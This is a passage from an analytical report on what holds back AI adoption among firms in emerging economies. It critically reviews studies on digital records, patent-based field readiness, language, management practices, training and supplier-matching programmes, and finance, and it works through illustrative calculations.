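(40 − 0.3 × 21) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 48 percent

The notebooks may not cause the difference. Firms that use them are probably smaller, with fewer staff who work at a computer, and would be less likely to use AI even if they had accounting software.

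The Nigerian result is about first use of AI, since the AI users among these firms mostly rely on chatbots. It is no evidence that a firm could run an agent or a sales forecast from paper records. According to the OECD's *An overview of prior research on the diffusion of artificial intelligence*, firms that rely heavily on digital technology tend to use AI more deeply.

Even deeper uses of AI do not all require the same sequence of digital tools. The factory's inspection camera needs a computer and labelled photographs of lids, but not CRM software or the cloud. A forecast needs sales and stock records but no website. Firms with a lot of software simply have more of the complements that different AI tools need. If a government made the grocer buy a digital till before it would help her with a chatbot, it would only delay her, though the till would be the right place to start if she wanted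 a sales forecast.

### Fields of technology that are ready for AI

A firm can have good records and still work in a field where nobody has yet made AI useful. Zeng and colleagues use the term "domain AI readiness" for the degree to which a technical field has combined with AI. They give the example of drug discovery, where early AI projects often failed partly because the biomedical data were scattered or inaccessible. Better shared databases later made such projects more productive.

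They measure readiness with Chinese patents. Patent offices label each invention with codes for its technical fields, and the study counts how often each field's code appears on the same patent as an AI code. It ranks the fields each year and scores them from 0.1 for the bottom tenth to 1 for the top tenth, with 0 for fields that never appear with AI. A firm's readiness is the average score of its fields, weighted by its patents:

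readiness = Σ (share of the firm's patents in field j × score of field j)

If the container factory had six patents in moulding, with a score of 0.5, and four in packaging, with a score of 0.3, its readiness would be 0.42.

The study covers more than 3,000 companies listed on Chinese stock exchanges, using data from 2016 to 2022. It rates each company's AI capability by the AI terms in its annual report, its AI-related assets and the share of its job advertisements that ask for AI skills. Companies in readier fields had more AI capability. The study also tests whether AI capability was associated with higher productivity the following year, and whether that association depended on readiness. It runs these tests twice, once with overall readiness and once counting only changes in the field itself, with each company's mix of patents held fixed.

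The table shows the difference in productivity associated with one more unit of AI capability (about 1.6 standard deviations), calculated from the study's coefficients.

| Readiness measure and outcome | Readiness of 0 (approximate %) | Readiness of 1 (approximate %) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall readiness, revenue per employee | −3.0 | −0.3 |
| Overall readiness, total factor productivity | −3.0 | −1.4 |
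| Changes in the field only, revenue per employee | −7.7 | +0.5 |
| Changes in the field only, total factor productivity | −5.7 | −0.9 |

Companies with more AI capability did worse in unready fields, and readiness reduced or removed the shortfall. Zeng and colleagues describe the overall effect in ready fields as positive, but only one of the four estimates is above zero, and it is too small to distinguish from zero. The evidence for a gain in new products is stronger, because companies with more AI capability in ready fields applied for more trademarks the next year.

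The study also uses provincial AI policies to isolate changes in AI capability that companies did not choose themselves. This makes the estimates 10 to 20 times larger, which Zeng and colleagues take as a sign that the true effects are larger too. More likely, the policies predict AI capability only weakly, and weak predictors can greatly inflate estimates.

A more basic problem is that the measure of AI capability includes ordinary digital technology. The search terms for AI assets include "computer", "server", "software" and "website", and those for annual reports include "mobile payment". A company could raise its score by replacing its office computers. The results may therefore partly reflect ordinary digital investment, some of which firms would need before they could use AI.

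The readiness formula divides by a firm's number of patents, so it is undefined for most firms in emerging economies, which have none. Zeng and colleagues don't explain how they treat a company in a year without patents. If they score it as 0, some companies are labelled "unready" only because they don't patent.

The idea could still apply to firms without patents. The grocer benefits if software companies have worked out how to forecast sales for small shops, even if she has never invented anything. Researchers could give firms like hers the readiness score of their industry. But patents record inventions, mostly by companies and research institutes, and a Chinese patent on retail forecasting doesn't mean that a shop in Kenya can buy a tool that works with its products and prices. The study's advice that unready firms wait until the technology matures also makes more sense for a listed company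 planning a large investment than for a grocer trying a free chatbot.

### Local languages as missing data

AI models learn a language from examples, so they usually perform worse in languages with little digital text or recorded speech. Premier Media's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* reports that the World Bank wants countries to make more local data available, including data in local languages, so that people can adapt AI tools to their own economies.

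Poor language performance does the most harm to chatbots and voice services, which need the least from a firm. They work with language alone, whereas a sales forecast uses numbers and dates and hardly depends on whether the labels are in English or Hausa. If a chatbot or voice service mishears an amount or writes a rude message to a customer, a grocer may reasonably give up on it, and she can't easily fix the problem herself. An owner who is comfortable in English can switch languages, which probably favours firms with better-educated owners.

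The World Bank's firm survey provides only weak evidence of how much language affects adoption. AI use is much higher in Kenya and Nigeria, where English is an official language, than in Thailand, where most business is in Thai. But the rate is only 23 percent in India, where English is also common in business. The six-country average implies a combined rate of around 25 to 30 percent for Jordan and Mexico, where firms work mostly in Arabic and Spanish respectively. Language alone can't explain this ranking, and the countries differ in many other ways.

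Comparisons within a country would be more informative. Researchers could compare Nigerian shops that serve customers in Hausa with similar shops that serve them in English, then see whether the gap in AI use narrows after a model that is much better at Hausa is released.

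## Management practices and organisational capability

Even with good records and a fast internet connection, a firm needs people who can choose an AI tool, fit it into daily work and notice when it goes wrong. Organisational capability is a firm's ability to change how it works and profit from the change. Managers, routines and skills all contribute to it, and a firm can be strong in one and weak in another.

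Suppose the container factory's production manager counts faulty lids every shift and pays a bonus when the month's total is below a target. These are structured management practices, meaning regular monitoring, target-setting and incentives. The manager left school at 15, so the factory has good practices without an educated manager. Workforce skill, meaning what the other employees can do, is fairly good because the machine operators are experienced and several can use a spreadsheet. But nobody at the factory has worked with image-recognition software or knows anyone who has. When a salesman offers an inspection camera that is "99 percent accurate", nobody thinks to ask how many good lids it would throw away. If 1 percent of lids are faulty and the camera judges 99 percent of both good and faulty lids correctly, it will reject 99 faulty lids and 99 good ones out of every 10,000.

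In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new information from outside, take it in and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends on related knowledge the firm already has, some of which comes from doing its own research. A firm that knows nothing about a technology therefore struggles to judge whether it is worth learning about, and can fall further behind as the technology advances. Hiring one expert will not help much if the expert never talks to the people who run the machines.

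The World Bank describes a six-employee software firm in San Salvador whose owner struggles to find people who understand what AI can and cannot do for a given task. The Bank also argues that only firms with good managerial practices, routines and absorptive capacity benefit from AI. This is too strong for the simplest uses, since a grocer needs none of these to judge whether a chatbot's message to a customer is polite.

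### How researchers score management practices

Researchers usually score management with a standard questionnaire. Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *More than just plug and play*, use a British government survey, with 16 questions in four groups:

- continuous improvement: whether the firm only fixes problems as they arise or also works to prevent them
- performance indicators: how many measures the firm tracks, and how often managers and staff review them
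- targets: how the firm sets goals, tells people about them and links them to rewards
- employment practices: how the firm promotes and trains people and deals with poor performance

Each answer earns between 0 and 1, and the firm's score is the average:

management score = (sum of question scores) ÷ (number of questions)

Suppose each group had only one question. The container factory tracks only faults (0.5), pays a bonus for meeting its target (1), repairs machines but rarely looks for the cause of a breakdown (0.3), and promotes the owner's relatives first (0). Its score would be the average, 0.45. The British firms in the study averaged 0.59.

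Management surveys that ask about performance indicators suit a factory with 80 workers better than a grocery with three, where the owner sees every sale and has little use for such indicators. *Business Practices in Small Firms in Developing Countries* (McKenzie and Woodruff, 2017) presents 26 questions for small businesses about marketing, stock, record-keeping and financial planning. In both kinds of survey, people describe their own business and may make it sound better run than it is.

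### Why capable firms might adopt more AI

A firm that tracks its performance knows where its problems are. If its counts show that one machine makes half the cracked lids, the manager has a specific use for a camera. The person who spots a use for AI may work far from head office. Among 574 British firms with several sites, Coyle and colleagues found that those that made decisions about new products at headquarters were 5.6 percentage points less likely to use AI. They treat this finding as tentative because firms that let each site decide, such as franchises, may differ in other ways.

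Monitoring also helps a firm judge whether a tool works. Suppose customers return about 10 boxes of lids a week, give or take 3, and the average falls to 6 in the four weeks after the camera arrives. A four-week average varies by only about 1.5, so the fall is probably real. A manager without earlier figures couldn't tell whether returns had really improved or the month was just lucky.

Good measurement could also reduce AI use, because firms that measure well find out sooner when a tool is useless. In the British data, firms with higher management scores were more likely to have tested or used AI. But among firms that had done either, the score did not predict which were using AI and which had only tested it. Management may matter more for trying AI than for keeping it, although some of the firms testing it had not finished their trials.

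Some of the gains from AI appear only if firms move workers to other jobs. Suppose an AI inspection camera costs a factory $4,000 a year and does the work of two inspectors who earn $3,000 each. The factory gains $2,000 a year if it moves the inspectors to other work that is worth their wages, but loses $4,000 a year if they stay where they are with nothing to do.

Managers who review figures every week also have a reason to keep them complete and in one place, which gives AI tools better data. Better data is probably not the whole explanation, because the British results held when Coyle and colleagues controlled for how many kinds of data analysis each firm used. Coyle and colleagues also suggest that employers who already watch their staff closely may want AI in order to watch them more.

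AI could make good management less necessary by doing some of a manager's thinking. *Digital Intensity, Global Value Chains, and Resilience* (Oikawa, Iwasaki and Ueki, 2026) suggests that generative AI may do this for some kinds of managerial work. In a Kenyan trial, however, an AI adviser helped strong businesses and harmed weak ones.

### Do better-managed firms use more AI?

In the World Bank's survey, roughly 38 percent of firms with above-median management practices used AI, compared with roughly 20 percent of the rest, a gap of about 17 percentage points. The better-managed firms were also about 12 points more likely to be in the top 10 percent for sophistication of AI use, which implies that about 16 percent of them were in that group, compared with 4 percent of the others.

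Part of this second gap reflects the difference in adoption, but good management is also associated with deeper use among firms that use AI. About 42 percent of the better-managed users are in the top group (16 ÷ 38), compared with about 20 percent of the other users (4 ÷ 20).

The British study comes from a rich country, but it measured management before most of the adoption took place. Coyle and colleagues matched firms' management scores from 2020 with the same firms' answers about AI in 2023. The main analysis covers 1,292 firms with at least ten employees, controls for size, age, industry and region, and leaves out firms that said AI was not applicable to their business. Each extra 0.1 on the management score was associated with a 2.6-percentage-point higher chance of using AI three years later. The margin of error is wide, at about 1.7 points either way.

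To compare this with the World Bank's result, one can work out the gap it implies between the better-managed and worse-managed halves of the British sample. If scores follow a bell curve, the averages of the two halves are about 1.6 standard deviations apart. The standard deviation is 0.163, so the implied gap in AI use is

1.6 × 0.163 × 0.263 ≈ 0.07

or 7 points. About 32 percent of the firms in this sample used AI, so the rates would be about 35 and 29 percent, a much smaller difference than in the six emerging economies.

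The two samples differ, however, because the World Bank included firms that saw no use for AI, while Coyle and colleagues initially left them out. When Coyle and colleagues counted these firms as non-users, overall adoption was about 11 percent. The gap then works out at a little over 5 points, with roughly 14 percent of the better-managed half using AI against 8 percent of the other half. This made the better-managed half about 1.7 times as likely to use AI, fairly close to the 1.9 times in the World Bank's survey.

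A firm's management score is a poor predictor of whether it uses AI. In the main British sample, AI users scored 0.61 on average and non-users 0.59, and both groups included many well-managed and many badly managed firms.

Coyle and colleagues also tested the four groups of practices separately. Firms whose score for performance indicators was one standard deviation higher were about 4 percentage points more likely to use AI. The difference was about 3.5 points for targets, and about 2 points each for continuous improvement and employment practices, neither of which was clearly different from zero. Coyle and colleagues recommend that training programmes concentrate on indicators and targets. The estimates don't support this recommendation, because the differences between them are small enough to be due to chance. British firms also averaged 0.87 for continuous improvement, which leaves little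 room for scores to differ between firms.

### Owners' education and the depth of digital use

The owner of a small business makes most of the decisions, so researchers often use the owner's education as a rough measure of managerial ability. Oikawa and colleagues did this for 2,864 firms in Indonesia, Malaysia and Viet Nam, most of them with fewer than 20 employees. Interviewers surveyed the firms by phone in 2023, and about one in six of those contacted responded.

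The study separates the breadth of digital use from its depth. Breadth is based on 23 tools, from mobile phones to robots. In simplified form,

breadth of firm i = Σ (Dᵢₗ − D̄ₗ) ÷ σₗ

Dᵢₗ is 1 if firm i uses tool l and 0 if not, D̄ₗ is the share of all firms that use it, and σₗ is its standard deviation. Dividing by σₗ gives rare tools more weight. Using a tool adds 2 points to a firm's sum if half of firms use it, and about 10 if 1 percent do. Depth is the share of a firm's employees who do digital work. A shop whose owner has ten applications on her phone would score high on breadth but low on depth if her staff used none of them.

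The table shows, in standard deviations, how both measures differ between otherwise similar firms. For education, the baseline is owners who did not go beyond middle school.

| Trait of the firm or owner | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Owner finished high school | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Owner went to vocational school | −0.26 | −0.26 |
| Owner has a university degree | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Owner has a graduate degree | 0.25 | 0.04 (not clearly different from zero) |
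| Firm sells to a multinational | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Firm has received public support | −0.07 (not clearly different from zero) | 0.41 |

Owners who finished high school used more digital tools than those who left earlier, but there is little sign that a degree adds to this. Part of the education gap comes from dealings with multinationals. Before the study controlled for these, the figures for breadth of digital tool use were all around 0.35 for high school, university and graduate degrees. The result for vocational schooling is based on only 4 percent of the firms.

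Firms that received public support used their tools more intensively but did not use a wider range of them. Officials may have helped these firms make better use of the tools they already had, or may have chosen firms where many employees already did digital work.

Oikawa and colleagues conclude that the digital divide among small firms is "fundamentally a capability divide". Their evidence is indirect, because the survey did not measure management practices. They also treat owners' age as a sign of practical experience, since middle-aged owners used far more tools than the youngest. But the youngest owners, aged 18 to 25, made up only about 1 percent of the sample, and older owners did no better on depth. Only 1 percent of the firms used AI, so the results are about digital tools in general.

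### Size, foreign ownership and talented owners

Something else could make a firm both well managed and keen on AI. The three studies differ in which alternatives they can rule out:

| | World Bank | Oikawa and colleagues | Coyle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of capability | Management practices | Owner's education and age | Management practices |
| Measured before the outcome | Partly | No | Yes, by three years |
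| Controls for size | No | Yes | Yes |
| Controls for foreign ownership | No | No, but for dealings with multinationals | Yes |
| Controls for owner's talent | No | Only through education and age | No |

Large firms need formal routines and can spread the cost of software over more sales. By a rough estimate, size could account for about 6 of the 17 points in the World Bank's survey. Size cannot explain the British result, which comes from comparing firms of similar size. Among the British firms that considered AI applicable, users were not noticeably larger than non-users. About 17 percent of users had 10 to 19 employees, compared with 13 percent of non-users.

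Foreign owners often bring both management routines and software from head office. In Britain, controlling for foreign ownership made almost no difference to the estimate for management. It could matter more in emerging economies, but there are limits to how much. Suppose 5 percent of firms are foreign-owned, all of them are in the better-managed half, and 80 percent of them use AI, compared with 28 percent of other firms. They would then make up 10 percent of the better-managed half and raise its adoption rate by

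0.10 × (80 − 28) ≈ 5 points

Even with these generous assumptions, most of the 17-point gap would remain.

It is harder to rule out that a talented or curious owner might bring in both better routines and AI. Measuring management first doesn't solve this, because the owner is there in both years. The order of events is also uncertain, because the British survey first asked about AI in 2023 and some firms may already have been using it in 2020.

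Coyle and colleagues try to answer this objection by looking at other technologies. They argue that if talented owners explained everything, management scores should also predict the use of robots, specialised software and specialised equipment. The scores do not predict this in their main analysis, but the result depends heavily on how the study treats firms that call a technology "not applicable". The table shows the difference in the probability of use between management scores of 0 and 1.

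| Technology | Leaving out "not applicable" firms | Counting them as non-users |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Cloud computing | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Specialised software | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Specialised equipment | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Robotics | −0.02 | 0.07 |

When all firms are included, management predicts the use of cloud computing and specialised software at least as well as it predicts the use of AI. The main analysis does not show this, partly because about 93 percent of the firms that consider cloud computing or specialised software applicable already use it, which leaves little variation to explain.

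Neither column is entirely right. A law firm rightly says it has no use for a welding robot, but a badly run factory may call AI "not applicable" only because nobody there has thought about it. Robotics is the best remaining evidence that AI is different. Only about 40 percent of the firms that consider robots applicable use them, yet management scores don't predict which ones do. This is not enough to rule out that some general factor, such as talent, gives some firms both better routines and more technology.

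### Changing management by experiment

An experiment can separate the effect of management practices from that of talented owners. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does management matter?*, ran one with large textile firms near Mumbai. They randomly chose firms to receive five months of free help from an international consulting company, with one month for diagnosis and four for making changes. These firms had 14 plants in the experiment, while six comparison plants received only the diagnosis. The consultants worked on 38 practices, such as recording defects by type, maintaining machines on a schedule and tracking yarn stocks.

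The plants that got the full help increased the share of the 38 practices they used by about 38 percentage points, compared with 12 points in the comparison group. Their productivity rose by about 17 percent in the first year because quality and efficiency improved and inventories shrank. The help was assigned at random, so differences in owners' talent are unlikely to explain the gain, but its size is uncertain because there were only 20 plants.

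The experiment shows that outsiders can improve a firm's management and that productivity can rise as a result. It took place more than a decade before ChatGPT and did not measure AI use, so it does not show whether the firm would then adopt more AI. The closest evidence is in a 2011 version of the paper, which reports that the plants that got the full help also used computers more, because the new practices required them to collect and analyse data. This supports the idea that better management leads to better records, which some AI tools need.

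*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) reports that nine years later the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors were short of time. The plants were still clearly better managed than those in the comparison group.

A similar experiment on AI adoption would have to be much larger. The consulting improved management by about 26 points out of 100 relative to the comparison plants. If the British estimates are right about the effect of management, an equal rise in the British score would increase AI use by only 5 to 7 percentage points. Researchers would need about 650 firms in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 25 to 32 percent. Five months of consulting for that many firms would be extremely expensive.

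Classroom training costs much less than consulting and suits smaller businesses. *Small Business Training to Improve Management Practices in Developing Countries* (McKenzie, 2021) reviews the evidence and reports average gains of about 5 percent in sales and 10 percent in profits. A course would probably change management less than the consultants in Mumbai did, so any effect on AI use would be even harder to detect.

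### Do management and infrastructure reinforce each other?

No high-quality study has tested whether good management raises AI adoption more in firms with better electricity or internet connections. The World Bank writes that investment in one area, such as infrastructure or skills, brings lower returns when a government neglects the others. This is plausible, but the Bank's firm survey results do not test it.

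Good management might matter more where infrastructure is good, because a well-run factory has better uses for a fast connection. Management and infrastructure would then be complements. But good management might instead matter most where infrastructure is worst, because a well-run factory in a town with frequent power cuts might buy a generator and a second internet line, while a badly run one would just stop work.

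Three studies come close to testing this:

- Coyle and colleagues found that management still predicted AI use when they looked only at firms that used at least one other technology, such as cloud computing. To see whether the other technology made a difference, they would need to compare these firms with firms that used none, and their sample had only about 70 of those.
- *From Exposure to Adoption* finds that European workers in jobs suited to AI are more likely to use it where employers provide more training and involve staff more in decisions. These are organisational conditions, but the study doesn't test whether their effect depends on infrastructure. It also leaves open whether they lead to AI use or both have a common cause.
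- Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012), in *Americans Do IT Better*, found that American multinationals in Europe got more productivity out of information technology than other firms did, mainly because of how they promoted, rewarded and dismissed people. This is good evidence that management and computers are complements in production. It does not show that they are complements in the decision to adopt AI, or that the same is true of a reliable power supply.

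Researchers could make a start with the Indian firms in the World Bank's AI survey, whose answers they can link to earlier interviews. Those interviews may have covered both management and infrastructure, as the World Bank's 2025 survey of Austria did. If so, researchers could divide the 1,355 firms into four groups, according to whether they had good or poor management and frequent or rare power cuts, and compare AI use across the groups. With equal groups and an adoption rate of 23 percent, the margin of error for the interaction would be

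1.96 × √(4 × 0.23 × 0.77 ÷ 339) ≈ 0.09

or 9 points. The comparison could therefore detect a strong interaction but would probably miss a modest one.

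## Knowledge of what AI can do, and programmes that supply it

An owner can run a firm well, with good records and a fast internet connection, and still not know what AI could do for the firm. The World Bank gives the example of a small farming cooperative that doesn't know about AI services for analysing soil. In the Philippine innovation survey of 2021, only about a fifth of firms said they were aware of AI, robotics and similar technologies, although far more must have heard of chatbots since then.

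Other owners know about a tool but see no use for it in their own firm. The purchasing manager at the imaginary container factory might use a chatbot to help his children with homework without realising that it could put five suppliers' quotes into one table. Some people know what they want from AI but lack the skills to get it, including the skill to judge the answer. A farmer with an AI advisory tool needs to know the local climate well enough to tell whether the advice suits the farm.

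Owners won't adopt a tool if they don't know about it or can't see a use for it. Those who lack skill may adopt it but gain less than they expected. An advertisement can make owners aware of a tool, but examples from similar firms are more useful for showing them what they could do with it, and skill takes practice. Better knowledge can also reduce adoption, since a factory manager who learns how to test an inspection camera might decide not to buy one.

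### The reasons firms give

In the World Bank's survey of six emerging economies, firms without AI most often gave lack of knowledge or high cost as their main reason for not using it. Firms that already used AI also named lack of knowledge among the main obstacles to using more. The other five answers in the published chart are worries about privacy or security, a lack of skilled workers, laws and regulations, a lack of data, and disappointment with AI in the past. The chart's axis ends at 30 percent, so even the most common answer came from less than a third of firms.

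Each firm could give only one answer, which makes the ranking hard to interpret when firms face several barriers. Suppose that 100 firms don't use AI: 25 lack only knowledge, 15 lack only money, 45 lack both, and 15 have some other reason. If the firms that lack both all answer "knowledge", knowledge leads cost by 70 to 15. If they all answer "cost", cost leads by 60 to 25. Either way, a free course alone could get at most 25 firms to adopt AI and a subsidy alone at most 15, while the two together could get up to 85 to adopt it.

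The answers also overlap. An owner who calls AI too expensive may not know that some chatbots are free. "Lack of knowledge" could mean any of the three problems above, and it is also an easy answer for an owner who has never thought about AI.

The seven reasons in the chart don't include electricity or internet access, so the ranking can't show that knowledge matters more than infrastructure. The chart also omits having no use for AI, an answer one would expect from many construction firms. Interviewers may not have offered these answers, or the World Bank may have left them off the chart. The Bank's catalogue entry for the Indian survey lists "Constraints on use of AI" as a topic but doesn't give the question's wording or the full list of answers.

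The survey covers only formal firms with five or more workers, and in India interviewers reached them by telephone. A shop with no power or signal had little chance of taking part. The interviewers worked in seven languages, but not in Bengali, Marathi or Gujarati. If owners who speak only one of those three languages know less about AI than other owners, the survey understates the lack of knowledge.

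Estimates based on firms that already use AI are the least precise. Only 12 percent of Thai firms use it, or about 43 of the 360 in the sample, yet Thailand makes up a sixth of the six-country average. If a quarter of those 43 firms gave a particular answer, the margin of error for that share would be about 13 percentage points. The sample may include somewhat more than 43 Thai users, because the survey over-represents large firms.

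### Showing start-ups how other firms use AI

Giving firms knowledge and watching what they do is a better test than asking them what they lack. Researchers did this in an experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups in middle- and high-income countries. All received access to leading AI models, credits to use them, and technical training, according to Harvard's D^3, a research institute that studies digital technology in business. A randomly chosen group also received case studies of companies that had organised their workflows, teams and business models around AI.

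McAulay reports on a personal website that half the start-ups were in this group. The other half had workshops on general business topics, such as identifying their ideal customer. Start-ups in both groups therefore knew about AI, could use it for free and had some training in it. The main difference was whether they had seen what other firms did with it, so the experiment is a good test of whether firms miss uses for tools they already have.

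Firms do seem to miss uses for AI. The World Bank reports that start-ups that saw the case studies found 44 percent more uses for AI than those that did not, mostly in product development and strategy. They also completed 12 percent more tasks, were 18 percent more likely to gain paying customers and had 1.9 times the revenue.

In another chapter, the Bank writes that the programme increased adoption by 44 percent. This is the increase in the average number of AI uses per firm, not in the number of firms using AI. If the comparison start-ups averaged 9 uses, the others averaged about 13. The experiment does not estimate how many firms without AI would start using it after seeing such examples.

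The revenue result needs the most caution, because a few very successful start-ups can dominate an average. McAulay quotes the original paper as finding the largest revenue gains "at the 90th percentile and above", meaning the top tenth of start-ups. As an extreme example, suppose 90 of every 100 start-ups earn $5,000 whether or not they see the case studies. The other ten earn $100,000 each without the case studies and $230,000 with them. Average revenue rises from $14,500 to $27,500, or 1.9 times, even though nine in ten start-ups gain nothing.

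The Bank gives no margin of error for the 1.9 figure, but it is probably wide because start-ups' revenues vary so much. If the standard deviation in each group were three times the group's average, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 1.1 to 2.7 times. In that case, the programme very likely raised revenue, but the increase could be anywhere from about 10 to 170 percent.

### The Czech AI Klub

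AI Klub was a programme for small and medium-sized firms in Czechia. The trial's public registration, *Creating Ecosystems for Innovation in SMEs* (Pereira-Lopez, 2025), describes group workshops in which owners practised using tools such as ChatGPT and the design program Canva Pro for marketing, sales, product development and finance. The workshops ran from October 2024 to February 2025.

Of 307 firms that expressed interest, 195 completed a first survey and 168 entered the trial. The researchers used a computer to assign the 168 firms at random to three groups of 56. They invited two of the groups (112 firms) to the workshops and kept the third as a comparison group with no programme.

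According to the World Bank, the Czech programme AI Klub increased AI adoption by 26 percent. This could mean a relative increase of 26 percent or an increase of 26 percentage points. If half the comparison firms used AI, the rate among invited firms would be 63 percent in the first case and 76 percent in the second. The word "percent" doesn't settle which is meant, because the Bank's figure of 17 percent for management practices turned out to be in percentage points.

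The distinction is important in a trial this small. If the result comes from the 168 firms in the registration, and about half of firms use AI, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 112 + 0.25 ÷ 56) ≈ 0.16

or 16 points. A rise of 26 points would be clearly different from zero, but a rise of 13 points could be due to chance.

The Bank adds that sales and profits grew more in participating firms than in "similar firms that did not complete the program". This comparison loses most of the benefit of random assignment, because firms decide whether to finish. Owners who attend every workshop probably have more time, more interest in AI or a clearer use for it than those who drop out.

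Suppose the workshops had no effect. Half of the 112 invited firms have keen owners, who finish the course, and 70 percent of these firms use AI. The other half drop out, and 40 percent of them use it. Comparing firms that finished with firms that dropped out would suggest an effect of 30 percentage points. Comparing all the invited firms with the comparison group would correctly show no effect, since both groups would have the same mix of owners and 55 percent of each would use AI.

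The first survey recorded sales, profits and business practices, so the researchers could match firms that dropped out with similar firms on those measures. They could match firms less easily on the owner's enthusiasm. It is also unclear from the Bank's wording whether the 26 percent comes from comparing invited firms with the comparison group or from comparing firms that finished with those that didn't.

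Pereira-Lopez registered the trial in April 2025, two months after the workshops ended. The registration lists AI adoption as a main outcome but does not say how the researchers would measure it. They could have counted the firms using any AI, or the business areas in which each firm used it. Choosing a measure after seeing some of the data makes it easier to find an effect by chance, though there is no sign that the researchers did this. AI Klub's results are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than a randomised trial normally provides.

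### Small firms in poorer countries

The start-up experiment is a poor guide to how much an ordinary small firm could gain. The start-ups had free tools and technical training, and new companies have few old routines to change. A grocer with three workers also has less need of AI for product development. The finding most likely to apply elsewhere is that people overlook uses for AI even when they have the tools. If founders of fast-growing start-ups overlook these uses, managers of traditional businesses probably overlook more of them.

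AI Klub is closer to what a government might offer in an emerging economy, because it taught ordinary small firms to use cheap tools. But the trial took place in Czechia, a high-income country, and all the firms in it had volunteered. Workshops in Kenya or India would need examples from shops that keep paper records and whose customers pay in cash.

The cost of workshops is another difficulty. Suppose a course costs $300 per firm and raises adoption by 13 percentage points, so that each additional adopter costs about $2,300. Gains of $5,000 a year from AI at the container factory would cover that cost in under six months, but gains of $100 a year at the grocer would take 23 years. Short videos or phone messages with a few worked examples would cost far less per shop, and could be worthwhile even if they persuaded far fewer owners.

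A programme for weaker businesses would also have to teach owners to judge AI's advice. In the Kenyan trial, an AI adviser harmed struggling businesses, whose owners were more likely to follow generic suggestions that didn't suit them, according to the World Bank. Persuading more of these owners to use a chatbot could make them worse off.

### Matching firms with suppliers

A firm that wants more than a chatbot usually has to find a supplier. The World Bank recommends that governments publish lists of AI suppliers and introduce firms to those suppliers, citing an experiment on business services in Nigeria.

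The experiment followed an earlier one in which paying for outside help did more for small Nigerian firms than spending the same money on training their owners. The help came either from a marketing or accounting company or from a consultant who found the firm a worker with those skills. The World Bank's *An experiment to test a business services marketplace* explains that this result raised the question of why firms didn't buy such services themselves.

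One possible reason was that firms didn't know whom to hire. Anderson and McKenzie, in *What Prevents More Small Firms from Using Professional Business Services* (2021), found that most small firms had not heard of most providers. In a policy brief, they add that firms lacked information about the providers' quality. Anderson and McKenzie therefore gave some firms information about providers on an online marketplace, along with quality ratings.

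Firms that saw the ratings preferred providers rated, on average, 0.2 to 0.4 points higher out of 5. But neither the information nor the ratings had a significant effect on whether firms hired anyone in the next six months. Anderson and McKenzie conclude that better information alone isn't enough to increase the use of these services. The World Bank's report mentions the change in preferences but omits the hiring result, which matters more to a government that wants more firms to adopt AI.

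The Nigerian result is probably a fair guide to AI tools that a firm has to buy and install. A rating might steer the container factory away from a bad inspection camera, but the factory would still have to pay for a good one and reorganise the work around it. The result is a poorer guide to chatbots, because a grocer who learns of a free one can try it in ten minutes, whereas a firm hiring an accountant has to commit money before seeing the work.

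A London programme called Grow with AI tried to test whether matching firms with suppliers helps them adopt AI. Valero, Riom and Oliveira Cunha describe the randomised trial, which involved shops, restaurants and similar businesses, in *Lessons from the implementation and evaluation of the Greater London Authority*. Some firms could attend events with suppliers, some had a caseworker and a voucher, and the rest received only written information. Firms in the first two groups took more steps towards adopting AI, but the organisers recruited too few firms to estimate the effect reliably. Recruitment is likely to be a problem for any such programme, because owners who see no use for AI have little reason to sign up to learn about it.

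*AI Adoption*, a registered trial with a planned 300 to 400 small and medium-sized firms, may help to separate the cost of AI from the difficulty of using it. All the firms were due to attend a half-day workshop in December 2025. The researchers planned to give about a third of the firms, chosen at random, no further support. Another group would get a year's free access to a paid AI tool, and the last group would get the same access plus nine months of free consulting. If the free tool makes little difference without the consulting, price is probably not the main barrier for firms that have had some training. The trial cannot measure the effect of the workshop, because all three groups were due to attend it.

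## The investment climate: finance, regulation, trade and competition

A firm can know exactly what it wants from AI and still not get it, because no bank will lend it the money or it has no way to pay a foreign supplier. Each part of the investment climate affects the decision to adopt AI differently, so researchers could test the parts separately:

| Part of the investment climate | What it changes for the firm | A comparison that would test it |
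|---|---|---|
| Finance | The cost of paying before the gains arrive | Firms just above and just below a lender's cutoff for credit |
| Regulation | The cost of registering, complying and changing systems | Similar firms before and after a rule changes |
| Foreign exchange | Whether the firm can pay a foreign supplier at all | Firms that get a foreign-currency card and similar firms that don't |
| Trade and foreign ownership | The size of the gain, and contact with firms that use AI | Firms whose exports grow because another country cuts a tariff |
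| Competition | What the firm loses by not adopting | Industries that a government opens to new firms and industries it still protects |

### Finance

A chatbot subscription is cheap and easy to cancel, so few formal firms would need a loan for one. Reorganising costs more, and the firm pays for it before it sees any gain. Suppose the imaginary container factory would have to spend $12,000, mostly on staff time and a contractor, to connect an AI tool to its stock and purchasing systems. It would then gain $5,000 a year for three years. At an interest rate of r, those gains are worth today

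5,000 ÷ (1 + r) + 5,000 ÷ (1 + r)² + 5,000 ÷ (1 + r)³

At 10 percent interest this is about $12,400, so the project is only just worthwhile. At 25 percent it is about $9,800, and the factory would lose money. The factory may not get a loan at any interest rate, because a bank can seize a moulding machine if the borrower doesn't repay but can't seize tidier stock records.

*AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), an OECD paper, lists limited access to finance among the barriers to AI in low-income and lower-middle-income countries. The World Bank's survey of six emerging economies provides only weak evidence for this. It compared AI use between firms with and without a bank account, and between firms with and without a loan or line of credit. The gaps were about 5 points on one measure and 10 on the other, and neither was clearly different from zero. The gaps in sophisticated use were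 smaller, at under 4 points. They should be larger if reorganising is the expensive part of AI, because finance would then matter more for sophisticated use than for having a chatbot.

These results don't rule out a large effect. The 10-point gap is not significant even at the 10 percent level, which implies a standard error of at least 6 points and a 95 percent confidence interval from −2 or lower to 21 or higher. Having a loan is also a poor measure of access to finance, since a firm without one may never have wanted to borrow.

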